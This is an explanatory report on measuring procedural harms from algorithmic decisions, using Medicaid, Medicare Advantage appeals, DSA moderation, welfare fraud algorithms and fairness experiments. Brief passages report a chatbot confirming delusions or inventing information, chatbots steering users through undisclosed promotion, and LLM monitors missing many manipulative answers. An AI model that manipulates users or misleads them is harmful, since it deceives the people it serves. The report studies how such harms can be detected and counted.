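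The usual remedy is to carry out the missing assessment and perhaps make a modest symbolic payment. The recommendation can also be conditional. In an example from the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, if the late assessment finds that "Mr X" needs extra care, the council must provide it and pay him a further £500 for the support he missed. The ombudsman can settle the procedural part of the complaint at once and leave the outcome open until there is evidence about it, without estimating how likely it is that he missed out on support.

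The ombudsman's cases can't supply a rate, because every investigation starts with a complaint, even though the ombudsman can then extend it to other people affected by the same fault.

### Half a million people and one faulty rule

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows what can happen when software is at fault. In 2023, states were checking the eligibility of people whose coverage they had continued under a temporary rule. A state must first try to renew each person automatically using data it already has, such as wage records, and should send a form only if that fails. People who don't receive or complete the form can lose their coverage without anyone finding them ineligible, which is called procedural disenrollment.

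*Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding* (Corallo and Tolbert, 2023) explains that thirty states were mistakenly checking eligibility by household instead of by individual. If a system couldn't renew everyone in a family, the state sent forms to all of them and ended everyone's coverage if the forms didn't come back. Children generally qualify at higher incomes than adults, so many of those who lost coverage were children whom the state's own data showed to be eligible.

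The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, told every state on August 30 to check for the fault. Three weeks later, it announced in *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) that nearly 500,000 people would get their coverage back. For scale, Healthcare Finance News reported that at least 7.1 million people had lost Medicaid by September 20.

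Each of these cases could have looked unremarkable on its own, because the file would show a form, a deadline and no reply. A reviewer who checked only whether the form had gone out on time would have passed the case. To find the fault, the reviewer would have had to ask whether the state should have sent that child a form at all.

The 500,000 figure is also only an estimate by the states that reported the problem. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto Renewal* (2023) noted that Florida had assured CMS it was checking individuals correctly, although hundreds of thousands of children in Florida and Georgia had lost coverage for procedural reasons. Georgia admitted the fault but was still working out how many people it had affected. Texas also said it was doing the checks correctly, but it was renewing almost no one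 automatically, so the total left out what the center considered a worse problem.

### What an AI reviewer could copy

The most useful practice to copy is random sampling from everyone the system refused, whether or not they complained. The lender gave a false reason in 25% of its 40,000 refusals, so a random sample of 800 would include about 200 with false reasons. An estimate from a sample that size would usually fall within three percentage points of the true rate.

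Small groups need samples of their own. New Mexico's Socorro County had an error rate of 0% in eleven months of fiscal 2025, 100% in the other month, and 20% for the year, which would fit a single error in five cases. A lender that wanted to know whether its Spanish-language letters were worse would have to sample extra Spanish-language letters.

The lender could use the SNAP form with few changes. A reviewer could record the reason the system used, the reason given in the letter, whether the two match, whether the letter is clear and whether it arrived on time. The result should have its own entry, with "unknown" as an option. Publishing every entry alongside the overall rate would avoid CAPER's main weakness. Having two people score each doubtful case would show how much the scores depend on the reviewer.

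The recorded reason is the hardest part to transfer to AI. A SNAP caseworker is supposed to put the reason for a decision in the file, with supporting documents. An AI system may produce only a score, or a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the decision. The reviewer might then have to rerun the model with one fact changed, which is possible only if the operator has kept the same version. Treating a missing record as a failure, as SNAP reviewers do, would at least give operators an incentive to keep one.

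Case review also requires a list of cases and rules to judge them by. SNAP reviewers start from a list of refusals and a detailed set of legal duties. Someone reviewing a city's benefits chatbot may have neither, and so would still need paired tests to find unequal service.

Once a reviewer has traced a sampled error to a rule in the software, the operator can search its records for everyone the rule affected, as the states had to do with Medicaid. Software makes this part of the job easier, because a caseworker's one-off mistake has no such rule to search for.

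## Usage logs, appeals and reversals in deployed systems

A case review covers a few hundred files, but operators of large AI systems keep far bigger records. A chatbot company stores millions of conversations, and an insurer records every refusal and appeal. Unlike paired tests, these records involve real people, and they are large enough to contain rare events. But someone still has to identify which conversations contain a harm, and appeal records show only what happened to people who appealed.

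### Looking for lost judgement in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

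A transcript rarely reveals a user's deeper values or what she did after closing the window. The researchers therefore mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, on three scales that run from none to severe:

- **Reality distortion:** a mild case is a chatbot that fails to correct a mistaken statistic. In a severe case it confirms a delusion or makes up information.
- **Value judgement distortion:** in a severe case, the user systematically hands her moral judgements to the chatbot.
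- **Action distortion:** in a severe case, the user hands over many decisions in different parts of her life.

A small model first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated those on each scale. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the user had been affected, such as acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. Software then grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

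The table combines the paper's figures with those in Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Type of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

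About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because a user who regrets sending a message may never return to the chat to say so.

The study is best read as a measure of how often people used Claude in ways that put their own judgement at risk. Its figures are not counts of steering, because most of the users asked for a verdict or a script and Claude provided it. Someone who sends a break-up message they asked Claude to write knows where it came from.

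User ratings also give a good reason not to rely on complaints. Rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, even when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs of a distorted action or value judgement, often because the user had expressed regret.

The rates of severe cases are less certain than the sample size suggests. To check the classifier, a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time, which is decent for broad patterns. But it found severe reality distortion in only roughly 1,140 of the 110,233 conversations it rated, or about 1%. If it had wrongly given that rating to just 1% of all the conversations, the true number could be close to zero, and 50 labelled conversations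 are too few to rule out an error rate that small. The first filter erred in the other direction, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential in a separate test. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

### Why most flags for a rare event are wrong

The same problem affects any search for something rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves steering, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations:

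- 100 involve steering, and the classifier flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 do not, and it flags 999 of them.

That makes 1,089 flags, of which 90 are right, or about 8%. If π is the true rate, r the share of real cases caught and f the share of other conversations wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

Catching every case would raise the 8% only to 9%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes tuning the model's instructions to minimise false alarms first, as long as the model still catches enough real violations. The paper also reports that the estimates correlated only weakly with users'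 confirmed reports, another sign that complaints are a poor guide to how common a problem is.

An operator can recover the true rate without knowing which flags are right. The share of conversations flagged is p = rπ + f(1 − π), which rearranges to

π = (p − f) / (r − f) = (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001.

This correction comes from epidemiology, where it adjusts for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI systems that grade other AI systems. A similar adjustment can change results substantially. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for four kinds of vulnerability in 2,977 British police logs. Correcting for the model's errors lowered all four estimates.

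For very rare events, though, the correction is fragile. Suppose the operator still sees 1.089% of conversations flagged but has slightly misjudged the false-alarm rate:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated rate of steering |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.21% |
| 1.00% | 0.10% |
| 1.05% | 0.04% |
| 1.10% | below zero |

People would have to read about 150,000 conversations without steering to estimate the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points. It would take much less work to read the 1,089 flagged conversations, find the 90 real cases, and divide by the 90% catch rate to get an estimated total of 100.

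The catch rate is then the weak point, because someone has to find the cases that the classifier missed. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental-health chatbot, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing how the software had classified them. If reviewers find no missed cases in n conversations, the rate of missed cases is probably below 3/n, or 0.5% for 600 conversations. That limit would be little help with steering, because it would allow up to 500 missed cases in 100,000 conversations, five times as many as the example contains.

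Error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to the same exam questions. On biology, the judges distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better for one model than for the other. In the worst case, applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. An auditor who compares steering in English and Spanish conversations would need separate error rates for each language.

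Real detectors of hidden influence are much worse than the one in the example. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) generated answers with and without ten kinds of manipulation, such as undisclosed promotion and invented consensus, and asked language models to tell them apart. Even when told exactly what to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. If 1 in 1,000 answers were manipulative, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. With only a general instruction to look for manipulation, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative answers, and Claude Opus 4 flagged 66% of the clean ones. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.4, the newest model tested, raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulative answers. The manipulation was overt and confined to a single answer, so subtler cases would presumably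 be harder to detect.

A classifier that processes one conversation at a time would miss some steering, such as the reading lists that favoured Anthropic's job offer.

### What appeals show about refusals in Medicare Advantage

People who appeal a decision identify the suspicious case themselves, so no classifier is needed. One of the largest sets of figures on appeals comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they pay for it.

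In 2024, the latest year with full counts, Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. The figures include all refusals, whether they came from a doctor, a simple rule or an AI tool.

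KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer but less complete figures, covering the largest insurers in 2025. These insurers refused 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the refusals that were appealed. The fall from 80.7% to 67% may not be a trend, because the newer reversal rate leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment. Insurers only had to publish percentages, so one that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected every appeal or received none.

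Comparing insurers' refusal rates can mislead when they receive different numbers of requests per member. In 2024 UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests, about three times Elevance's 4.2%. Both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members, however, because UnitedHealth received 1.0 request per member and Elevance received 3.0.

### How many of the other refusals were wrong?

It is tempting to apply the 80.7% to everyone and conclude that insurers wrongly refused more than three million requests. The data can't support that. For now, call a refusal wrong if the insurer would have reversed it on appeal. If a is the share of refusals appealed and v is the reversal rate, then

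lowest possible share wrong = a × v = 0.115 × 0.807 = 9.3%

highest possible share wrong = a × v + (1 − a) = 0.093 + 0.885 = 97.8%.

Insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals. Another 3.6 million were never appealed, so nobody tested them, and their share of all refusals equals the gap between the bounds.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals. People probably appeal more often when the treatment matters a lot, when they have good records, and when their doctor's office will do the paperwork. If so, the unappealed cases are weaker on average, and the upper bound falls to 80.7%. This assumption is plausible, but procedural harm could make it false. A patient who got a false reason for a refusal, or never learned how to appeal, may have a strong case that never reaches a reviewer.

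The differences between insurers don't establish whether reversal rates are high because only the strongest cases are appealed, either. If that were true where appeals are rare, Kaiser's reversal rate should have been very high, since its members appealed just 1.6% of refusals, but it was the lowest in the group, at 51%. Centene's was the highest, at 95.5%. However, Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, so its refusals may be a different kind of decision. Reversal rates also vary by type of treatment. In traditional Medicare in 2022, 64% of appeals over medical equipment succeeded, but only 22% of those over certain hospital outpatient services did.

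A reversal doesn't prove that the first refusal was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and sent it with the appeal, in which case the refusal was reasonable on the evidence available. Incentives also affect appeals. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF reports that the health department's inspector general has suggested this encourages insurers to look harder at appeals. An insurer can also uphold a bad refusal, so even the 9.3% is a firm minimum only if we assume that appeals reach the right answer.

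A random sample of unappealed refusals would be far more informative than another year of appeal statistics. If independent doctors reviewed 1,000 of them, much as state reviewers sample food-benefit cases, they could usually estimate the share they would reverse to within about three percentage points. Checking the letters in the same files would show how many patients had received an accurate reason and usable instructions for appealing.

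### What is known about insurers' prediction tools

The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used it to cut off care that patients' doctors considered necessary. When the case began, Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that it could involve thousands of people in 21 states. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

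It is established that UnitedHealth used the tool, but not that the tool caused wrongful refusals. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, notes that the case has survived a major challenge and that UnitedHealth has had to hand over internal information. Neither is a finding that the allegations are true.

The widely repeated claim that the tool has a "90% error rate" is also an allegation, and it illustrates the selection problem. The complaint bases the rate on the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, but also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. On those figures, about 0.18% of all refusals were reversed, and almost nothing is known about the rest.

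KFF has found that Medicare Advantage insurers refuse care after a hospital stay at substantially higher rates than care in general. nH Predict deals with this kind of care, so the pattern fits the allegation. But insurers would have reason to examine such care closely even without an algorithm, because it is expensive. In traditional Medicare, a stay in a skilled nursing facility averaged $16,000 in 2023. The federal data cannot separate the two explanations because they include neither the type of service nor whether a tool contributed to the refusal.

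### Half a million reversals would be a rounding error

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a reason when they remove or restrict content, and to send those reasons to a public database. Users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent settlement body. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users challenged 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them.

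According to heise online's *50 million times right*, platforms now make about half of all moderation decisions without human control. That figure can't be used to estimate how many reversals corrected a machine's mistake. The database records how a platform made each decision, but the complaint totals come from separate reports, and nothing links a removal to the result of its appeal. Automated removals could be reversed much more often than human ones, or less often.

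Missing outcomes also make reversal rates uncertain. In the second half of 2025, the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions, fully or partly, in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39%. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes. If those are included, the rate could be between 28% and 56%.

The independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, but those cases came from the few users who persisted after the platform had turned them down. An overturned decision also doesn't always mean a wrongful removal. According to its *Transparency Report*, Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, also accepts complaints about harmful posts that a platform left up.

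Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database*, examined 353 million records that eight social media companies submitted to the database of reasons in its first 100 days, and compared them with the companies' own transparency reports. They found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, with X's the most inconsistent, and that the companies only partly followed the required structure. Even a consistent record shows only the reason a company filed, which may not be the reason the system used, as with the invented lender's letters.

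A platform can also reverse many decisions and still run a poor appeals process. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence to their appeals. Without these, an appeal is little more than a second look at the same post, and a count of reversals would not show whether users could submit them. RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that shortfalls in reporting and appeals could bring fines of up to 6% of global revenue.

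### People flagged and then cleared

An investigation can burden people even when the final decision is right. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to flag housing-benefit claims for possible fraud or error. In 2024 The Guardian reported official figures showing that about two-thirds of the claims the algorithm flagged over three years were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had been investigated although their claims were correct.

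By the standard of the steering classifier, being right a third of the time is quite good, and it may spare people trouble. Suppose random checks found a problem in one claim out of ten. Officials would have to investigate 900 correct claims to find 100 problems, compared with about 200 correct claims if they used the algorithm. But a record of final decisions would show nothing wrong with any of these cases, even though each claimant had to produce documents, answer questions and perhaps worry about losing the rent money.

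An unnecessary investigation isn't necessarily a procedural harm, because any system of checks will investigate some honest people, and random selection treats them all alike. The case for counting it as a harm is stronger when officials don't tell people why they were chosen, or when the selection singles out some groups without good reason.

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients for investigation. In 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and found that it used 315 inputs, including age, sex and knowledge of Dutch. Being a woman, having children or struggling with Dutch could raise a person's score. Two people with equally honest claims could therefore face different odds of being investigated, even though both would keep their benefits.

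To count this burden, an agency would have to record everyone it investigated and cleared, what each investigation involved, and whether it delayed any payments. The agency could then compare how often equally honest people in different groups were investigated. Random checks would also help, because it can't tell from flagged cases alone how many honest people the model didn't flag.

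## What affected people notice and report

When an algorithm picks a claimant for investigation, she knows that officials want her documents, but she may not know that an algorithm picked her. Complaints and surveys can record only what people like her notice and how they judge it. Researchers have tested those judgements by controlling what people see and what they can do about it.

### Dividing food with an algorithm

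Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 groups divide food and drinks worth $1 to $5 each. Participants gave each item points to show how much they wanted it, and an algorithm on a public website, Spliddit, allocated the items, which they kept. They rated the fairness of the result on a seven-point scale three times:

1. when they first saw it;
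2. after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and a table of everyone's points and items;
3. after a chance to change the allocation, first alone and then in a group discussion.

The explanation had mixed effects. Some people who had missed their first choice gave higher ratings once they saw that everyone had received about equal value. Others had been content until the table showed them that someone else had done much worse. The explanation alone did not convince people who had thought their own result unfair that it was fair.

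Explaining the decisions led some participants to blame themselves for a bad result, because they thought they had entered the wrong points. Others found it hard to object because their points suggested they had done well. One woman hadn't got what she wanted but struggled to say so, since everyone could see that she had received her second choice. An operator could therefore get fewer complaints by explaining its decisions, without treating anyone better.

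After the third stage, every group considered the algorithm's allocation fair, although only 22% of the groups had changed it. Some participants had tried other allocations and found nothing better, which is a good reason to accept the original. It's also possible that having the power to change a result is enough to satisfy people. But every group got both that power and the discussion that came with it, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

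Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023) argue in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that researchers should study explanations together with the ability to contest decisions, since an explanation alone may not give people a voice. Lee and colleagues' results fit that argument, but their study is a weak test of it because only a few dollars' worth of food was at stake.

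### What people want from an appeal

Appeals on social media seem to improve perceived fairness less. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment on unfavourable content moderation decisions, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals led people to rate the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or to feel more in control.

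One likely reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues' groups could change the allocation themselves, whereas an appeal leaves the decision with the platform. The result is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which job seekers were much more likely to choose a hiring system that offered an appeal. But they were choosing between hypothetical systems in advance, and people can want an appeal beforehand yet get little comfort from it after a decision goes against them.

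People may also want an appeal for reasons that have little to do with fairness. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In their online study, people who wanted more control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer as a way to exert influence and to make sure the reviewer understood them.

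Job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether errors were common or rare. That finding doesn't establish that people value a fair process for its own sake, because someone who wants a second chance to persuade a human would want it even if the first decision was correct.

People also can't always say what they need. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that public submissions about contesting algorithmic decisions asked for familiar remedies, such as complaints procedures, ombudsmen and human review. Few considered whether procedures designed to catch human mistakes would work for an opaque algorithm.

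### Do people know that a system judged them?

Surveys of attitudes toward AI don't measure what affected people notice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions. Someone can hold that view without knowing whether an AI system has ever rejected her.

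Asking people whether an AI system has judged them helps only partly, because some who say no may have been judged without being told. An employer could avoid this ambiguity by surveying a random sample of the applicants its system had screened. It could ask whether they knew about the system, received a reason for the decision and had a way to appeal, then compare their answers with its files.

Questions put to affected people would need careful wording. New York City requires employers that use certain hiring tools to notify candidates and explain how to request an alternative process, but it doesn't require employers to provide one. A candidate could truthfully report that the employer had told her how to request an alternative, even though none existed.

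Appeal counts can miss many affected users, as Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users shows. According to *Designing for Contestation* (2021), 230 of the users had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed said they didn't know how or expected no response. Platforms had told users they could appeal but had given them no instructions. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, add that users complained of getting no reply and having no access to a human.

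These answers are more useful than a rating of fairness because users can observe directly whether they received instructions or a reply. But the survey can't be used to estimate a rate for all users. Nearly half of these 475 people had appealed, whereas 11.5% of refusals in Medicare Advantage were appealed. The two settings differ, but people who answer a survey about content removal may also be unusually willing to contest it.

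### Satisfied by too little, or angry at a fair refusal

Self-reports can be wrong because people may feel fairly treated when the process gave them nothing of substance, or resent a fair process that refused them.

There is good evidence that people can value having a say even when it changes nothing. Wang and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which having a say raised people's judgements of fairness even when it came too late to affect the decision. They also cite a 2018 study in which people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. A hollow explanation could have a similar effect. However, Vaccaro and colleagues' null result suggests that empty gestures don't always work.

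People can also overlook an unfair procedure when the outcome favours them. In the experiment in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour. This effect was larger than the drop in ratings when the algorithm was described as very biased against particular groups. An operator could therefore raise an algorithm's fairness ratings more by approving more people than by removing a serious bias.

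Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people trusted identical assessments less, and considered them less fair, when they were attributed to an algorithm instead of a human. This gives operators an incentive to hide their AI systems, because an operator that discloses its system may score worse than one that doesn't.

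The two errors can even make complaints fall as the harm grows. Take the invented lender, which gave a false reason in 10,000 of its 40,000 refusals. Suppose that 5% of the people with false reasons say the reason was false, because most of the false reasons sound plausible. Suppose also that 20% of the people with true reasons say the same, because they resent the refusal. Then

complaints = 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.20 × 30,000 = 6,500.

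Only 500 of these complaints, or about 8%, are right. If the lender doubles the number of false letters to 20,000, then

complaints = 0.05 × 20,000 + 0.20 × 20,000 = 5,000.

Complaints fall as the harm grows whenever people given true reasons are more likely to complain than people given false ones. In a hypothetical example, complaints drop by 23% while the harm doubles.

### Varying the process and the result separately

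An experiment can separate the two influences by assigning the process and the result independently. Researchers might tell half the participants that they got a loan and half that they didn't. Within each half, they would randomly give some people a fair process and others a faulty one that the participants could recognise, such as a refusal to look at their evidence. Here are some invented average ratings on a seven-point scale:

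| | Fair process | Faulty process | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Refused | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The average effect of the process is (0.5 + 1.0)/2 = 0.75 points. The average effect of the result is (6.0 + 5.5)/2 − (4.0 + 3.0)/2 = 2.25 points. Someone who compared only the raw ratings would conclude that approved people with a faulty process had been treated better than refused people with a fair one. The process had a larger effect on refused people's ratings, which matches a classic finding Wang and colleagues mention, that procedural fairness matters most to people with unfavourable results.

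Wang and colleagues' experiment varied the hiring system's error rate but not the result each respondent received. It can therefore show how people weigh accuracy against procedure, but not how rejected applicants would judge the process. It did put respondents in the applicant's position, which matters because people judge decisions about themselves differently from decisions about others.

Even a well-controlled fairness rating may partly measure expectations about results. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia report two experiments in which ordinary people considered proceedings before AI judges less fair than those before human judges. Offering a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. But the remaining preference for humans seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on procedure itself. Researchers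 can reduce this problem by telling participants how accurate each judge is.

None of these designs detects a fault that participants can't see. To measure how much people mind a hidden fault once they know about it, researchers have to reveal it afterwards, ask again, and compare the answers, as in the e-book experiment where readers learned which books the chatbot had been promoting. An ordinary satisfaction survey would miss this change.

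### Finding new failures and judging their importance

Complaints are most useful for finding failures that nobody had thought to test. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), participants thought aloud about invented cases, such as a system automatically rejecting an employee for promotion. Some found the process degrading, and one objected that there was "no sense of negotiation". An auditor comparing approval rates would have had no reason to look for either problem.

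In the appeals that Vaccaro and colleagues collected in 2020, people disputed the decision about their post, the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the system's inconsistency. A form with a single box for "this post did not break the rules" would have recorded only the first of these objections. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes later workshops in which affected users asked for representation, better communication and more compassion.

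*'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examined the experiences of users who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. It found loopholes in the automated appeals that left room for discrimination. Participants in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* repeatedly raised autonomy, which is not one of Leventhal's six rules. One worried that Kiva would be "playing God" if it told lenders which loans were fair.

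Surveys can also help show how much each safeguard matters. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that job seekers surveyed by Wang and colleagues would choose a hiring system.

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human decides, with suggestions from AI | 28.7 |
| AI screens first, then a human decides | 25.7 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
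| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

For comparison, cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% added 28.5 points, about as much as having a human decide. Audits scored low, but they may find a bias that no individual applicant could see, so the score alone isn't a reason for regulators to drop them. People may also overrate a human decision-maker who approves whatever the system recommends. In the loan scenario in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), adding a human supervisor did not affect perceived fairness, perhaps because the human oversaw the decision instead of making it.

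People's behavior is also an unreliable guide to what they accept. On a five-point scale, Wang and colleagues' respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI hiring at 3.24 on average, but rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85. Applicants who need a job may put up with a process they consider wrong.

Surveys of *expected* harm need similar caution. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, asked 400 students whether 14 kinds of harm, including manipulation and bias, would result if AI inferred personal data about them and used it in education or hiring. The students expected the use of traits such as creativity and motivation to cause inconsistent and biased decisions in education, but not in hiring. Their expectations are useful for deciding what to explain or investigate, but they don't show that hiring systems are more consistent.

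Complaints can't show how common a failure is, but an auditor can use them to decide what to count in a random sample of case files, such as unanswered appeals.

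## Court cases about the process rather than the result

When a complaint reaches court, a judge can order a company to hand over records that an applicant would never otherwise see. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions and examined at what point people's challenges failed. Stewart uses "case" loosely, to include regulators' enforcement actions, official audits and even Amazon's decision to drop a hiring tool after an internal audit.

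### Five ways a challenge can fail

Stewart describes five failures, in the order in which a person would meet them:

1. **Opacity:** nobody tells the person why the decision went against her.
2. **Explanation without evidence:** she gets a reason but can't check it. An applicant refused for "insufficient credit history" can't see whether the lender read her history correctly.
3. **Evidence without a forum:** she has evidence but nowhere to take it, for instance because a platform that removed her post offers no appeal.
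4. **A forum without standards:** she can appeal, but nobody has set out what would make an appeal succeed, so reviewers can decide as they like.
5. **Standards without remedies:** she wins and nothing changes. A credit bureau might admit an error and leave it in her file.

The hypothetical lender's 10,000 false letters belong under the second heading, because the recipients were given a reason but could not find out that it was false. Stewart argues that most law and research on algorithmic decisions deals only with opacity, so an organisation can comply by sending an explanation that no outsider can test.

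Lack of evidence was the main obstacle in about three-quarters of the 168 cases, and opacity in only 7%. The 7% figure doesn't measure how common opacity is, because people who never get a reason for a decision will seldom know they have a case.

### Who wins with evidence and who wins without it

Among the resolved cases, people with no access to evidence about the system succeeded in 1 of 11. Those with full or partial access succeeded in 101 of 109, or 93%. Success meant a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. People lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no evidence.

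The paper's totals are a little unreliable. The list of cases at the end adds up to 1 success in 14 without access and 94 in 101 with it. It also has 53 unresolved cases, instead of the 48 in the main results. The gap in success rates is just as wide on either count.

Access to evidence may be a sign of a good case rather than the reason it succeeded. Stewart doesn't claim that access wins cases, and the data couldn't support that claim. Lawyers turn away clients whose claims they can't prove. Companies often settle when they face damaging disclosures, and judges may order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong. Government agencies, which choose their targets and can often compel disclosure, had access in all 34 of their resolved cases.

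The coding makes this worse because it partly measures how good the case was. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, such as "the system penalizes applicants over 50", and no access if their claims stayed general. But vague claims are more likely to lose regardless of access.

Stewart also did all the coding alone. After two weeks, Stewart recoded 50 cases and gave the same answer on access in 47 of them, which is evidence of consistency but not that other coders would agree. There is some reason to think they would disagree. The paper records six lawsuits against online platforms as having full access to evidence and failing because of Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. But the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, under anti-terrorism law, before the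 plaintiffs had obtained evidence from Twitter.

The 48 unresolved cases matter less than one might expect. They include 17 of the 28 cases without access and 31 of the 140 with it. Suppose that all 17 eventually succeed and all 31 fail. The success rates would then be

without access: (1 + 17) / 28 = 64%

with access: 101 / 140 = 72%.

Even this extreme assumption leaves a gap of eight points. Nobody can do the same calculation for the cases that were never filed.

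Case reports are much better at showing how a failure works. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected older applicants. It also alleged that one rejected applicant got an interview after reapplying with a more recent date of birth. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000. The case shows what information the software allegedly used and how an outsider could detect its use.

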